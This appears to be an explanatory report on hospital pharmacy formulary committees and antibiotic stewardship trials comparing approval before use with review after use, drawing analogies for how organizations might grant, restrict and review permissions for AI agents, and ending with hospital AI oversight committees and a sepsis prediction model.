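To manage conflicts of interest, voting members at UCSF disclose their financial ties every year, including stock in drug companies and jobs held by close relatives. A member with a conflict may join the discussion after disclosing it but should not vote. Members who fully recuse themselves leave the room for the deliberation and the vote, as does the doctor championing the drug. Ciccarello and colleagues want doctors who make requests to disclose their ties too, and there is some evidence that this matters.

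Chren and Landefeld (1994), in *Physicians' Behavior and Their Interactions with Drug Companies*, surveyed doctors at one university hospital about their dealings with drug companies. They included all 40 full-time doctors who had asked for an addition to the formulary between January 1989 and October 1990, and 80 others, picked at random, who had not. Of the 120, 105 replied.

The doctors who made requests had about five times the odds of the other doctors of having taken drug company money to attend or speak at symposia, or to do research. Doctors were also more likely to request drugs from companies they had dealt with. The odds that a doctor had requested a particular company's drug were 13 times as high if the doctor had met that company's representatives, and 19 times as high if the doctor had accepted its money. The last figure is very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval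 from 2.3 to 157.

Chren and Landefeld also found that doctors were more likely to request drugs from companies whose representatives they had met than drugs from other companies. A general enthusiasm for new drugs would not explain that. But a doctor who already likes a drug may seek out its maker, and companies often pay researchers who know their drugs well. The study did not show that the requests were bad. *Physicians and the pharmaceutical industry*, a later review of research on such contacts, reported the same link between meetings and requests. An organization can easily ask an employee who wants a new permission for an AI agent whether the vendor suggested it.

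The oncologist's request then goes to a pharmacist, who writes a review of the evidence in a standard format. Ciccarello and colleagues want every statement in the review to cite evidence or be marked as a conclusion or an opinion. Randomized trials and analyses that pool them should carry the most weight, while case reports and expert opinion can help where stronger evidence is missing. The committee should use dossiers from the manufacturer only "with the utmost caution". The review also covers practical hazards, such as a name that looks or sounds like another drug's.

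Much of the review compares the new drug with those already on the formulary. If a new nausea drug works as well as an existing one and is as safe, the committee can compare their costs, including price, nursing time, monitoring and longer hospital stays. If it works somewhat better and costs much more, the committee has to use its judgment, because there is no agreed standard for what an improvement is worth. An organization could make a similar comparison when someone asks to let an agent send email. It may find that an agent that only drafts messages for a person to send would do nearly as well.

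At the UCSF meeting, a member moves to accept the recommendation, another seconds it, and the committee discusses it. Members then have at least three days to vote electronically. A motion needs the approval of only one-third of the committee, which would be five people if only voting members count. Amish churches, by contrast, are uneasy with a bare majority. The hospital announces the result in a newsletter and updates its electronic records, but the minutes are confidential, so outsiders cannot check how closely the committee examined a drug.

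Ciccarello and colleagues recommend a faster review for urgent requests, such as a new drug for a disease that has no other treatment, with written criteria for when to use it. A serious new safety concern can also justify a faster review, so committees can use it to restrict or remove a drug as well as to admit one.

### The status a drug receives

The committee can give the nausea drug one of several statuses. The table follows the definitions in the UCSF charter, with examples from the ASHP guidelines and UC San Diego Health. *Formulary Reconciliation* (Martino, Stevens and Park, 2024) describes UC San Diego Health's formulary.

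| Status | What a doctor may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full listing | Prescribe it without special justification | The immediate-release form of tacrolimus, a transplant drug |
| Restricted by specialty | Prescribe it only as a member of a named group, or with that group's approval | Chemotherapy, for oncologists |
| Restricted by condition | Prescribe it only for a named illness | Tocilizumab, for a dangerous immune reaction to some cancer treatments |
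| Restricted by place | Use it only in named parts of the hospital | Drugs that paralyze muscles, in operating rooms and critical care |
| Not on the formulary | Ask for an exception, with a reason | A drug the committee has refused or never considered |

UCSF also lists some drugs that it does not keep in stock and buys only when a doctor orders them. Before dispensing others, the pharmacy must confirm that an insurer will pay.

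When a doctor at UCSF uses a restricted drug outside its approved criteria, the hospital treats it as a drug that is not on the formulary. The same rule would work well for AI agents. If an organization lets an agent send meeting reminders, nobody should be able to cite that decision as permission for it to send invoices. UCSF's *Formulary Extensions & Changes to Existing Formulary Medications* requires anyone who wants a restriction changed to submit evidence and the exact wording of the proposed decision.

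Some restrictions require approval before use. A specialist service may have to approve each order before the pharmacy dispenses the drug. Hospitals often apply this rule to antibiotics, and researchers have tested its effects in controlled studies. A medical director may also have to approve the use of an expensive drug that the committee thinks has little or no role in the hospital.

### Exceptions and automatic substitution

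When a drug committee refuses a drug, some patients can usually still get it. Ciccarello and colleagues recommend that every hospital have an exception process, because a formulary designed for most patients will not suit all of them. Good reasons for an exception include an allergy to the listed drug, failed treatment with it, or a condition that no listed drug treats. The hospital should also record these exceptions so that the committee can look for trends. If the oncologist's drug lost the vote but doctors kept getting exceptions for it, the committee might have reason to reconsider.

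At UC San Diego, a pharmacist who receives an order for an unlisted drug first looks for a listed alternative. If there is none, the pharmacist can fill the order when it is clinically appropriate. If the drug costs more than $5,000, the threshold Martino and colleagues report, a manager must also approve the order. This keeps ordinary exceptions fairly easy, since only expensive ones need a second person.

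Hospitals also handle unlisted drugs by automatic substitution, which pharmacists call therapeutic interchange. The committee approves a written protocol that specifies which listed drug may replace another drug, and at what dose. The two drugs are chemically different but should have similar effects. A pharmacist can then make the switch without calling the doctor, though the doctor can opt out. Ciccarello and colleagues distinguish this from making the same switch without prior authorization, which is illegal. Substituting a generic, which has the same active ingredient as the brand-name drug, is simpler and usually needs no committee decision.

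Substitution lets staff get to know a smaller set of drugs and saves money, with hospitals reporting savings from under $10,000 to over $1 million a year. Its risks have been studied less. Patients often take a different drug at home, and *Effect of therapeutic interchange on medication reconciliation during hospitalization and upon discharge* points out that the forced switch may raise the risk of error. An organization could write similar protocols for software, naming the approved agent that takes over when an employee asks for an unapproved one. The employee would need to know about the switch and be able to object.

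### Checking drugs after admission

If the committee admits the nausea drug, it should review the drug again later. Ciccarello and colleagues recommend evaluating newly added drugs after 6 to 12 months, especially those that doctors might misuse or that could cause harm. UCSF typically follows the same schedule and examines safety, results in patients, whether doctors kept to the approval criteria, and how actual costs compare with the forecast. The last two checks are possible only because the committee wrote down its criteria and expectations when it admitted the drug. Amish churches seldom specify what would count as failure, so they have no such record.

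The committee can also set a reassessment date when it admits a drug. It should also regularly review whole classes of drugs, such as all anti-nausea drugs, including those it has not listed. A class review can catch problems that a check on one drug would miss. For example, the oncologist's drug might work as promised but be redundant because a cheaper equivalent is now available.

Re-review can loosen a restriction as well as tighten one. UC San Diego had limited palonosetron, an anti-nausea drug, to outpatients. After looking at current cost and usage, its pharmacists proposed letting the blood and cancer service use it for inpatients. When a drug's price has fallen, they also try to remove restrictions that the hospital imposed when it was expensive.

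Committees remove drugs for many reasons other than a safety scandal. Matlala, Gous and colleagues (2020) observed 26 meetings of 13 committees in South Africa's Gauteng province for *Formulary Management Activities and Practice Implications*. Members removed drugs because of cost, or because doctors had stopped prescribing them, supplies had run short, or the national list of essential medicines had changed. One district committee discussed removing an injected seizure drug from primary clinics because patients who receive it need monitoring, though the drug remained suitable for hospitals.

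### Why admission can't be the last check

Even a careful committee will admit drugs whose dangers nobody yet knows. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 through 2010. It counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (prominent warnings on a drug's label) and FDA safety communications. By February 2017, 71 of the drugs, or 32 percent, had had at least one.

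The median time from approval to the first safety event was 4.2 years, and about three-quarters of first events came more than two and a half years after approval. A hospital's evaluation at 6 to 12 months would have been too early to catch most of them. It might still have found local misuse, but the committee would also have needed a way to hear about later warnings and act on them.

Most of the pivotal trials behind FDA approvals enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist's report on the study. A side effect that affects one patient in 5,000 has less than a one-in-five chance of appearing even once among 1,000 patients, so it may become visible only after many thousands of people have taken the drug.

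A later safety event does not mean that the FDA was wrong to approve the drug. Of the 123 events that Downing and colleagues counted, 61 were boxed warnings, 59 were safety communications, and only three were withdrawals, so the usual response was to warn doctors about a drug and leave it on the market. The study also counted regulatory actions rather than injured patients, and a regulator that looks harder for problems will take more actions.

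In an earlier study, drugs that reached the market through accelerated approval, which relies on early signs of benefit, had safety events at about twice the rate of other drugs. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) reports later safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs, with a median time of 2.2 years to the first. Most of these actions were ordinary additions to the warnings on the label, which the earlier study left out, so the two results can't be compared directly. At most 12 of the 52 drugs had an action of the kinds the earlier study counted.

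An organization can't use these numbers to decide how often to re-review an AI agent. A pill is chemically the same four years after approval, but an agent may get a new model or tool in next month's update. The argument against relying on a single check at admission is therefore at least as strong for agents as for drugs. The right interval between reviews is probably shorter for agents, and some reviews should follow a change to the agent rather than a fixed schedule.

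### From single hospitals to hospital groups

Drug committees used to belong to individual hospitals. As hospitals have merged into larger systems, many systems have moved drug decisions to a central committee. Cleveland Clinic's *Keys to Developing a System-Wide Pharmacy and Therapeutics Committee* describes one such change in 2010. Each hospital had previously kept its own formulary. In a comparison, 80 percent of the entries at the main campus and the regional hospitals already matched, and the group spread the major changes over several years.

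Specialty panels now review requests in fields such as neuroscience or transplants. A doctor from the main campus and one from a regional hospital co-chair each panel, and both sit on the central committee, which votes every quarter. A review takes about three to six months. Local committees carry out the central committee's decisions and may add restrictions, but they can't make exceptions. A regional hospital can, for instance, choose not to stock a drug that its patients don't need.

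Mandy Leonard, who directs formulary management there, says a single formulary causes less confusion for staff who work at several sites and lets the group save money at every site at once. *Beyond the formulary* (2025), a podcast from the health care services company Vizient, reports that an expert panel reached similar conclusions about system-wide committees. Both speakers had senior jobs in medication policy at large hospital systems, so they know the work well but are hardly neutral. These accounts explain why a hospital group might prefer one committee, but they do not compare how patients fared before and after the change.

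*Management of Hospital Formularies in Ontario* describes many regions of Canada where individual hospitals, rather than a central body, still make formulary decisions. A company with several departments could use the Cleveland arrangement as a compromise, with a central group setting the widest permissions an agent may have and each department able to narrow them.

### What surveys and records of practice show

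*Experience Of The Health Technology Assessment Committee* (Gomez, Filloy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Hospital Italiano de Buenos Aires received 111 requests to add drugs to its formulary from 2017 through 2023 and granted 90 of them, or 81 percent. The workload grew quickly, with 50 of the requests arriving in the last two years.

A high approval rate might mean that a committee approves almost anything, that doctors submit only requests they expect to pass, or that somebody turns weak requests away before a vote, as the chair and secretary can at UCSF. An organization that approves 81 percent of requests for agent permissions would have to look at the refused and abandoned ones to tell which explanation applied.

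The most useful national figures for the United States come from ASHP's surveys of pharmacy directors. In 2013, 60.4 percent of hospitals had a strict formulary, with tight limits on unlisted drugs, according to *ASHP national survey of pharmacy practice in hospital settings* (Pedersen, Schneider and Scheckelhoff, 2014). The share rose from 63 percent in 2016 to 73 percent in 2019, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *12 key trends in hospital pharmacy from the ASHP annual survey*.

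The low response rate to the 2019 survey makes the trend less certain. ASHP contacted directors at nearly 5,000 hospitals, but *ASHP national survey of pharmacy practice in hospital settings* (Scheckelhoff, Ganio and colleagues, 2020) gives a response rate of 10.8 percent, which means about 525 hospitals replied. Becker's Hospital Review mistakenly described the survey as covering all the hospitals contacted. In 2013 the response rate was 28.9 percent, from a smaller sample. If directors with well-run formularies are more likely to answer, the true share of strict hospitals is lower than 73 percent, and some of the increase may reflect who replied.

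Milder restrictions are more common. In 2010, 92 percent of hospitals reported using automatic substitution together with a restricted formulary. Substitution became more common again between 2016 and 2019, according to Drug Topics' *ASHP annual survey reveals key trends in health system pharmacy*. Over the same period, the share of hospitals whose protocols let pharmacists choose the product and dose fell from 77 to 72 percent.

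There is less evidence on how often committees revisit their decisions. In Gauteng, Matlala and colleagues found that more than half of the committees they observed reviewed their formulary lists. They attended only about two meetings per committee over a year, so they could have missed some reviews, but the result suggests that not every committee reviews its list regularly. Martino and colleagues write that even the published guidance contains little on how to maintain a formulary over decades.

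### Where practice falls short

Committees often judge costs more crudely than the guidelines recommend. In Gauteng, South Africa, they mainly considered the purchase price, and a member of one committee said the hospital needed a health economist because "the committee is looking at just the drug costs". *Join the Club* (Shank, 2010) reports a survey of 319 American pharmacy leaders, who said formal economic methods influenced only 13 percent of formulary decisions. In a 2006 survey of Canadian hospitals, fewer than half of the committees reported using economic criteria.

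Sometimes doctors don't know that the committee exists. *Selection of medicines in Chilean public hospitals* reports that only 16 of the 41 doctors interviewed knew of a local policy involving a drug committee, and only seven of those could name its functions. The other 25 thought the way to get a drug onto the list was to ask for it in the pharmacy. Committee members thought highly of the formality and transparency they had brought to the process.

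Exceptions can also grow until they undermine the list. The main public health care provider in Qatar has a well-defined process for unlisted drugs, but *Investigating physicians' views on non-formulary prescribing* reports that spending on them rose from 61 million riyals in 2013 to 71 million in the first eight months of 2016. At that pace, the total for 2016 would have been more than 70 percent higher than in 2013. Higher prices or sicker patients could explain part of the increase. A committee should still investigate such a trend, since it may have refused to list drugs that doctors need or made exceptions too easy to get.

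Restrictions also become outdated and inconsistent when nobody maintains them. At UC San Diego, staff had typed each one into the formulary as free text for about ten years. Martino and colleagues reviewed the 880 entries that carried a restriction or other qualification and found 309 different descriptions, many with the same meaning. Some entries no longer matched what doctors did. One drug still needed approval from the infectious disease service although it had left the market, and several skin creams were labeled "restricted" although the committee had never evaluated them.

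Because of the confusion, one patient with a reaction to cancer immunotherapy waited several hours for treatment while staff sought approval for infliximab, even though the hospital already considered that use appropriate. In other cases, staff approved drugs they should not have.

Three pharmacists met every eight weeks for about 12 months to clean up the list, and cut the 309 descriptions to 155 within six standard categories. They decided against enforcing the restrictions through alerts in the electronic health record, because doctors already see too many alerts and because two copies of a rule can end up different. Ciccarello and colleagues instead recommend showing restrictions on the screen when a doctor prescribes. Software that controls an AI agent could block a forbidden action without showing anyone an alert, but it would also enforce outdated rules.

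## Controlled studies of approval before use and review after use

Hospitals have compared two ways of enforcing a drug committee's limits on restricted antibiotics: approval before use, and review after use, which usually comes a few days into treatment.

Antibiotics are the best-tested case because overusing them makes bacteria resistant, which harms future patients as well as current ones. *Feasibility of Core Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions in Community Hospitals* (Anderson, Watson and colleagues, 2019) reports that 30 to 50 percent of antibiotic use is inappropriate. Many hospitals try to reduce that share through a stewardship program, usually a small team of pharmacists and infectious disease doctors.

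### How each method works on a ward

Suppose a patient comes in at 8 p.m. with a high fever, and the doctor suspects a bloodstream infection. The doctor doesn't know which bacterium is responsible, so would usually prescribe a broad-spectrum antibiotic, which works against many kinds of bacteria. A nurse also takes blood for a culture, in which the laboratory grows any bacteria present and tests which drugs kill them. The results take a day or more.

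Under approval before use, a doctor's order doesn't go through at first. *Evaluation of a successful fluoroquinolone restriction intervention among high-risk patients* describes how this worked for one group of antibiotics at UW Hospital in the United States. An on-screen message told the doctor that the drug was restricted. The doctor then had to page the stewardship program, where an infectious disease physician or a pharmacist was on duty from 7 a.m. to 11 p.m. every day. Outside those hours, the doctor could give a conditional dose without asking anyone.

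Other hospitals make similar allowances at night. At a Vietnamese hospital described in *Investigation on the Use and Preauthorization of Carbapenems at A National Hospital*, the head of the clinical department can release a restricted drug outside working hours. In a survey of American pediatric programs reported in *Strategies, personnel, and diversity of pediatric antimicrobial stewardship programs*, 61 percent of those that required approval let doctors start a restricted drug overnight and ask for permission to continue it. Patients who fall ill at night therefore often receive one or two doses before the drug is approved.

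Under review after use, the order at 8 p.m. goes through without interruption. *The State of Stewardship Research* (Buckel, 2017) describes the version that Johns Hopkins tested. Two members of the stewardship team reviewed patients who had been on antibiotics for at least 48 hours, and met the medical team in person at the same time every weekday. After 48 hours the culture results have often arrived, so the reviewers can recommend a narrower drug or stopping treatment. The doctor may ignore their advice. Some hospitals review cases daily and others only twice a week, according to *Antimicrobial Stewardship in the Hospital Setting*.

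### The Johns Hopkins trial

American guidelines published in 2016 strongly recommended both methods but gave no data to help choose between them. Pranita Tamma and colleagues at Johns Hopkins had compared them directly in a trial reported in Healio's *Post-prescription review associated with fewer days of antibiotic therapy* (2016). Starting in September 2013, two medical teams worked under approval before use and two others under review after use. After four months and a one-month break, the teams swapped methods for another four months. The trial covered 5,379 adult patients, of whom 1,508 received antibiotics.

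Antibiotic use fell while teams worked under review and stayed about level while they worked under approval, whichever method they had started with. Researchers usually measure use in days of therapy, which count each antibiotic a patient receives on a given day as one day. The median was 8 days of therapy per 1,000 patient-days under approval and 6 under review. Studies calculate this measure in different ways, so figures are safer to compare within a study than between studies.

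Infectious disease clinicians also judged whether each patient's treatment followed guidelines. On day 1, 34 percent of patients under approval and 41 percent under review were on treatment that did not follow guidelines, so approval led to better first choices. By day 3, the share had risen to 57 percent under approval and fallen to 36 percent under review, probably because many patients no longer needed a broad antibiotic once their culture results came back, and under approval nobody went back to check whether they still needed it.

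Buckel reports no difference between the methods in length of stay or deaths in the hospital. Tamma and colleagues favored using both methods, but advised hospitals that lack the resources for both to prioritize review. Their trial involved only four teams in one hospital. All four had worked under approval before the trial, so some of the benefit of review may have come from its novelty.

### The opposite result in Pennsylvania

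*Comparison of Prior Authorization and Prospective Audit with Feedback for Antimicrobial Stewardship* (Mehta, Haynes and colleagues, 2014) studied a hospital whose results worsened after it switched from approval to review. In June 2009 the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania stopped requiring approval for three common antibiotics and began reviewing the patients who received them. The study compared the 24 months before the switch with the 24 months after and covered 55,336 patients.

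Before the switch, use of broad-spectrum antibiotics against gram-negative bacteria, a large class of bacteria, had been falling by 4.00 days of therapy per 1,000 patient-days each month. Afterwards it rose by 0.80 a month. Length of stay had also been falling before the switch and increased afterwards.

The study's abstract describes an increase of 4.80 a month, which is easy to misread. *Prior Authorization versus Prospective Audit with Provider Feedback* (Jenkins, 2015) explains that this is the change in the trend, from a fall of 4.00 a month to a rise of 0.80. The abstract's increase of 9.65 a month for all antimicrobials is probably also a change in trend. If so, total use, which had been falling by 9.75 a month, leveled off after the switch.

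Jenkins also points out that use of antifungal drugs rose after June 2009 although they still required approval, so something else at the hospital may have increased prescribing. But use of the gram-negative antibiotics that still required approval did not change significantly, which is what one would expect if the switch had increased prescribing.

Differences in how the two hospitals ran review may explain part of the conflict. Reviewers at Johns Hopkins met the doctors face to face and reviewed the cases of patients on any antibiotic, while those in Pennsylvania covered only three drugs. The Johns Hopkins teams also worked under review for just four months at a time. Doctors might take a reviewer's advice seriously for four months but less so over two years.

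### Four hospitals that refused strict approval

Johns Hopkins and the University of Pennsylvania are large academic centers with many specialists, but Anderson and colleagues ran their trial in four community hospitals in North Carolina, where pharmacists did the checking alongside their other work. They had planned to test strict approval, but the hospitals judged it infeasible, mostly because their leaders believed that doctors did not want their prescriptions restricted. As a compromise, doctors could give the first dose without approval but needed a pharmacist's approval to continue. Each hospital used this method for six months and review after use for another six, and the order varied between hospitals. The pharmacists' checks covered 2,692 patients.

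| Result of the pharmacists' checks | Approval after a free first dose | Review at about 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Culture results were available | 28% | 53% |
| Pharmacist judged the antibiotic inappropriate | 20% | 41% |
| Pharmacist recommended a change | 29% | 39% |
| Patient moved to a narrower drug or stopped | 13% | 29% |
| Dose changed | 16% | 10% |
| Doctor followed all the advice given | 64% | 54% |

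Pharmacists found twice as many inappropriate prescriptions under review as under approval. This doesn't show that doctors prescribed worse under review, because the pharmacists had more information by the third day, and a drug that was reasonable on the first day may no longer have been. No second reviewer checked the pharmacists' judgments.

Compared with the same months a year earlier, antibiotic use fell by about 4 percent under review and did not change significantly under the modified approval. The estimates are imprecise and their confidence intervals overlap, so the trial is weak evidence that review reduces antibiotic use more than the modified approval does. Length of stay barely changed under either method. The trial is even weaker as a test of approval before use, because every patient could get the first dose without approval.

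### What happened when approval stopped

Two more recent studies examined hospitals that dropped approval for reasons unrelated to research. Hospitals in Calgary, Canada, ended it in May 2022 when they moved to a new electronic record. *Assessing the impact of discontinuation of formulary prior authorization on antibiotic prescribing* (Zeggil, Nickonchuk and colleagues, 2024) compared Calgary with Edmonton, which did not require approval. After adjusting for Edmonton and a comparison drug, it found no significant change in the use of the restricted drugs. Use did drift upward, and the follow-up lasted only about eight months, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

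*Effectiveness of Augmented Prospective Audit and Feedback in Reducing Carbapenem Use* (Son, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital in Seoul that suspended its antibiotic stewardship work in early 2024 because of a national medical strike. Use of carbapenems, a group of powerful broad-spectrum antibiotics, increased. The hospital introduced ordinary review in December 2024, then added ward rounds and repeated feedback in January 2025. Carbapenem use fell by 30.9 percent. Among patients whose doctors had not followed the initial advice, the share whose drug was stopped or changed rose from 25 percent (6 of 24) to 58.5 percent (31 of 53).

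The Seoul study compares review with no program at all, and it covers only three months of the stronger version. Still, it suggests that how reviewers follow up matters a great deal. An organization that emails employees a weekly list of their AI agents' mistakes may benefit much less from review than one where someone discusses the mistakes with employees in person.

### What the wider research adds

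The 2017 Cochrane review by Davey and colleagues covered 221 studies of ways to improve antibiotic prescribing in hospitals, 58 of them randomized trials. According to the summary in *Responsible use of new antibiotics for critically ill patients suffering from infections*, the programs shortened treatment by an average of 1.95 days, from a baseline of about 11, and probably shortened hospital stays by about 1.12 days. The risk of death was 11 percent with or without a program. *What every intensivist must know about antimicrobial stewardship* reports that restricting prescribing and helping doctors prescribe well, for example through feedback, were each independently associated with better compliance.

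These results are good evidence that hospitals can cut antibiotic use without more patients dying. They don't show which method is better, because much of the research compared a program with no program. Buckel's summary of the review lists more comparisons between methods among the field's needs.

*Systematic review of implementing stewardship activities to promote appropriate antimicrobial use* (McKay, Tetteh and colleagues, 2026) covers 250 studies and sorts their results by method. About 70 percent of the studies that used approval or restriction reported mixed effects on antibiotic use and related measures, the highest share for any method. About half of the studies that used review and feedback reported only benefits. But 83 percent of all the studies used several methods at once, and about 91 percent compared results before and after a change. The review therefore can't isolate the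 effect of approval, and studies with mixed results may just have measured more things.

The best-supported conclusion is that approval improves the first prescription and review improves treatment over the following days. The studies had conflicting results on which method reduces total use more. No direct comparison showed that either method saves more lives, and the results on length of stay were inconsistent.

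Recent trials also show that review can fail. *Prospective Audit and Feedback by Antibiotic Stewardship Teams to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (2026) reports a trial that introduced review at discharge in 10 hospitals in a staggered, randomized order, covering 21,842 admissions. The reviews did not reduce how often or how long doctors prescribed antibiotics for patients going home, although prescribing improved for some uncomplicated infections.

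### Prompts at the moment of ordering

A doctor can also get advice while writing an order, without needing permission. In trials reported by ContagionLive (2025), hospitals added computer prompts that steered doctors toward standard antibiotics instead of broad-spectrum ones. Researchers pooled four randomized trials with 413,901 patients who had stayed in the hospital more than three days. After the initial period, hospitals with prompts used 11 to 23 percent less broad-spectrum treatment than hospitals with routine stewardship.

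One of the trials, *Improving empiric antibiotic selection*, involved 118,562 patients with skin and soft tissue infections at 92 hospitals. The share who received a broad-spectrum antibiotic at the start fell from 55.4 to 43.0 percent with prompts, and from 57.0 to 56.0 percent without them.

These studies are much larger and better designed than the ones comparing approval with review. They suggest that a good first choice affects the rest of the treatment, which supports the case for acting early. UC San Diego's pharmacists avoided alerts because doctors saw too many, but a prompt that offers a better option at the right time can evidently still work. The software equivalent might be an agent that suggests saving a message as a draft when an employee asks to send it to a large mailing list.

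### The work of reviewing

Both methods take a lot of staff time. In the North Carolina trial, pharmacists spent a median of 5 to 19 hours a week on the checks, depending on the hospital, and still reached only 31 percent of eligible patients. They handled approvals only on weekdays between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m., and nobody later checked orders written at night or on weekends. Strict approval at all hours would have required staff overnight and on weekends.

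Review after use can be more flexible than approval before use, since a case from Saturday can wait until Monday. This may be one reason review is more common. In *Antimicrobial stewardship programs in a network of Canadian acute care hospitals*, about 90 percent of hospitals with a program used review and 37 percent used approval.

*Positive effects of audit and feedback on antimicrobial use in hospitalized patients* (Engel-Dettmers, Al Naiemi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether doctors on the urology wards of a Dutch hospital would learn from the review of a few cases and prescribe better for everyone, which would make review less work. Antimicrobial use fell only among the patients whose cases the reviewers had looked at. This was one specialty in one hospital, but an organization should be cautious about checking a small sample of an agent's actions and expecting the rest to improve.

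In *Thinking Beyond the “Core” Antibiotic Stewardship Interventions*, Jenkins and Tamma (2021) raise a more basic objection to both methods. They accept that approval and review reduce unnecessary antibiotic use, but argue that both wrongly make the stewardship team, rather than the treating doctor, responsible for good prescribing.

### Delays and ways around the rule

The most serious worry about approval is that it will make a sick patient wait for a drug. *Guidelines for Antibiotic Prescription in Intensive Care Unit* lists delayed treatment as a possible disadvantage of approval and avoiding the delay as an advantage of review. The Cochrane review raised the same concern and added that restriction can damage trust between infectious disease specialists and the doctors on the ward.

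Research on American health insurers, which often require approval before they will pay for a drug or procedure, shows how bad delays can get when approval is slower. AJMC describes a study of 205,896 prescriptions that insurers initially rejected for lack of approval. Insurers eventually approved 54 percent of them, but only 7 percent on the same day. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Researchers Find Measurable Patient Harm Linked to Prior Authorization* (2025) summarizes a review of 25 studies that linked such requirements to delayed care, preventable hospital admissions and worse cancer survival. These findings illustrate the risks of slow approval but don't measure the harm done by hospital programs, because insurers decide whether to pay from outside the hospital and can take days, while a hospital pharmacist answers a page.

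Hospitals can reduce delay by releasing the first doses automatically, but if approval is required only until 11 p.m., a doctor who expects a refusal has a reason to wait until after 11 to order. *Evaluation of a hybrid antimicrobial restriction process* looked for such behavior at a large academic hospital that allowed provisional doses before approval. It found no sign of teams exploiting the rule to get extra doses, and 88 percent of use met the hospital's criteria. Compliance was lower, at 72 percent, for provisional orders that were not followed by an infectious disease order. The hospital handled only about 14 restricted orders a month, so the rule may have been easier to enforce than one covering common drugs.

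Doctors can also avoid the reviewer by choosing a different drug. In the North Carolina survey, 25 of 80 clinicians (31 percent) said they had done so at least once. The share was 26 percent after the approval period and 38 percent after the review period. These numbers are too small to show that review causes more avoidance, but they suggest that some doctors dislike having to discuss their prescriptions at all, even when they are free to ignore the advice.

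Controls on a tool are sometimes meant to shift use to alternatives. *Carbapenem-Sparing Antimicrobial Stewardship in Internal Medicine* describes a department that let doctors start carbapenem antibiotics freely but released at most seven days' supply. A pharmacist helped reassess the case on days 3 and 5, and treatment could not continue past day 7 without a new assessment. Carbapenem use later fell, while use of several alternatives rose. Anyone who restricts one tool should therefore also measure use of the alternatives. For example, if a company limits what its approved agent may do, employees may turn to an agent the company has never vetted.

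The seven-day limit is also a useful model for permissions. An organization could set an agent's access to a shared folder to expire after a week unless someone renews it.

### Stricter formularies and the use of other care

The avoidance studies looked at which antibiotic a doctor chose instead. Susan Horn and colleagues asked more broadly whether limiting drugs leads patients to use more of other kinds of care. They studied six health maintenance organizations (HMOs), American health plans that provide care through their own or affiliated doctors. One had no formulary, and the other five had formularies of varying strictness. According to a 1996 report in Managed Care, a trade magazine, the researchers followed 12,997 patients for a year. The patients had asthma, ear infections, arthritis, ulcers or high blood pressure.

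In *Intended and Unintended Consequences of HMO Cost Containment Strategies* (1996), Horn and colleagues reported that patients generally used more health care where doctors had less choice of drugs, even after accounting for how ill the patients were. One plausible explanation is that a patient whose cheaper drug works badly or causes side effects may need another appointment or end up in the hospital. In a follow-up, *Formulary Limitations and the Elderly*, Horn, Sharkey and Phillips-Harris argued that older patients were at particular risk.

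The study can't show that strict formularies caused the extra care. Critics told Managed Care that the study's "greatest flaw" was the lack of a baseline, since nobody knew how much care patients had used before the plans introduced their formularies. A plan might have adopted a strict formulary because its costs were already high. The large number of patients doesn't solve this problem, because they belonged to only six plans, which could have differed in other ways, such as how readily their doctors scheduled follow-up visits.

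In *Limiting Access to Psychiatric Services Can Increase Total Health Care Costs*, Horn (2003) defended her approach by arguing that detailed records of ordinary care may be a better guide to good results at low cost than randomized trials. Such records capture effects that a narrow trial would miss, but more detail about the study year can't replace data from the year before. A drug company also had an interest in the question, since a Pfizer division funded a 1996 symposium paper in which Horn described the project.

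Her question is still worth asking about AI agents. A company that forbids an agent to manage calendars will avoid some mistakes, but its employees will spend time scheduling meetings themselves. The company could measure that time fairly easily if it recorded how long scheduling took before it changed the rule.

### Why these are not studies of admission

The hospitals in the antibiotic trials had already decided to stock the drugs. A doctor at Johns Hopkins could prescribe a broad-spectrum antibiotic under either method, and the trial measured how the method affected the drug's use. It could not show whether the hospital was right to stock the drug. The same is true of the studies in Pennsylvania, North Carolina, Calgary and Seoul.

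These trials are therefore relevant to AI agents once an organization has granted a permission and has to decide how closely to check its use. Even then, the value of a later review depends largely on whether the reviewer can still change the outcome. Review worked for antibiotics partly because a patient on day 3 often had several days of treatment left, which the doctor could shorten or change. If an agent sends a confidential file to the wrong client, a review three days later can help prevent the next mistake but can't recall the file. Approval before use makes more sense for an action like that, provided the reviewer examines it. The pharmacists in these trials looked at the patient's records, which is a much closer check than clicking "approve" on nearly every request.

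Horn's study comes closer to testing how drugs are admitted for use, because the plans differed in which drugs they made available, but it has no baseline. A proper test would need hospitals that agreed to be randomly assigned either to add a new drug in the first year or to wait. Researchers could then compare all patients in the two groups of hospitals, including those who never received the drug. For antibiotics, they would have to track resistance for years, since it can take longer to appear than most trials last.

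## Program records of hospital committees that approve AI

Many hospitals now review AI much as they review drugs, with a committee that decides which tools staff may use. Eaneff, Obermeyer and Butte proposed a similar approach in 2020 and called it "algorithmic stewardship", echoing the antibiotic stewardship programs hospitals already ran. *Algor-ethics*, an article on AI in critical care, describes it as oversight throughout an AI system's life, from training and validation to ongoing evaluation. Each institution would adapt the process to its own data, equipment and culture.

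Hospitals soon began to set up such bodies. Duke Health, in North Carolina, started adding models to an oversight program in January 2021. That July, a veterans' hospital in Tampa, Florida, approved the charter of an AI committee with seven subcommittees. A year later, the committee was evaluating a few commercial products for pathology and radiology, according to *Establishing a Hospital Artificial Intelligence Committee to Improve Patient Care* (2022).

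Duke's program began with predictive AI, which estimates things such as a patient's risk of returning to the hospital. Committees now also review generative AI, which writes text such as visit summaries.

### The sepsis model

Drug committees can rely heavily on trials from other hospitals, because a pill contains the same ingredient everywhere. A predictive model may work well in one hospital and badly in another, since its results depend on who the patients are and how staff record their care.

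The best-known example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that hospitals try to catch early. Epic, which leads the American market for electronic health records, offered the model to hospitals. In 2021 researchers in Michigan tested it independently and found that it missed real cases and flagged false ones, according to *Duke AI Health*. Both kinds of error can do harm, because staff may assume that a sick patient the model didn't flag is fine, and may stop paying attention to its alarms.

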